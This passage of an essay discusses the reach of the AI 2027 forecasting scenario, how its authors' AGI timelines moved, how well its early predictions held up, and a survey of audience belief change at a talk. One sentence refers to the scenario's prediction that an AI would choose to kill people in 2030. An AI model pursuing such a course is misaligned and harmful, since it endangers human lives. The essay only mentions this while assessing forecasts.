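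Within weeks of the scenario's release in April 2025, almost a million people had visited its website and 166,000 had watched one long interview, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Its authors spoke at Harvard and OpenAI, and appeared on programmes including *The New York Times*'s technology podcast and Glenn Beck's conservative talk show. Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario, according to *AI Futures Project*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The audience figures don't show how many visitors finished the scenario or changed their minds, and nobody seems to have tested its effect on readers' beliefs.

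### When the dates move

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the single year in which its authors thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most likely to arrive. They define AGI roughly as AI better than top human experts at virtually every task. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance of AGI would reach 50%, were later.

It is easy to confuse the most likely year for AGI to arrive with the year by which it will probably have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance does not pass 50% until 2029. The forecaster also thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027, which readers are unlikely to guess from a story called *AI 2027*.

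The median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by the time they published. Lifland says that moving the story's events by a year would have taken a lot of work. Revising a story takes longer than revising a forecast because each date in the story depends on the earlier ones.

By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030, and newspapers reported that he had delayed the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several of them had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. Voss (2026) was still making this mistake in October, reporting in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. By his own record, it had moved by about two and a half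 years.

By then the forecasts had already changed direction. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought its forecasts for automated programming forward by more than a year. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 after all, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The main reason was a METR report on how fast Anthropic was progressing. Calculations based on that report suggested that AI was already speeding up research as much as it did five months later in the scenario.

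A reader who saw only the January headlines would think the forecast had failed, though the November update alone might suggest it had been right all along. Someone who followed every change might trust the authors more for admitting their errors, or less for changing their minds so often. No experiment has tested which reaction is more common. A delay also makes temporal distancing easier, because a reader can accept the whole story but not expect it to happen until 2034.

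Forecasters can earn trust by giving dates, but not by giving vague warnings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommended the scenario partly because Kokotajlo had written an earlier one in 2021 that now reads like a garbled but reasonable history of the years that followed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario's first year and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but the best score on a programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% they had expected.

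These checks cover only the ordinary part of the story. An accurate forecast of OpenAI's revenue is some evidence that the authors understand the industry, but very little evidence that an AI would choose to kill people in 2030. Readers could easily give the later chapters too much credit because the early ones impressed them, or dismiss the later chapters because they caught an early mistake.

### From reach to belief

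A short survey can measure an audience's beliefs. At the Harvard book talk, people answered a few questions on their phones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote, reports that about an hour of talk and discussion raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times.

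Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. If films work in the same way, *The AI Doc* would have its largest effect on the general audience Roher wanted, and hardly any effect on people who already follow the debate.

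That is a big assumption, because the Harvard audience could question the speaker. Their average answer at the start was also about ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, and some people may have raised their answers because they knew the speaker hoped they would.

The Center for Humane Technology already asks its supporters to host screenings of *The AI Doc*. Hosts could ask their guests the same questions before the film, after it, and again a month later. The effects of a single climate story had mostly faded after a month.
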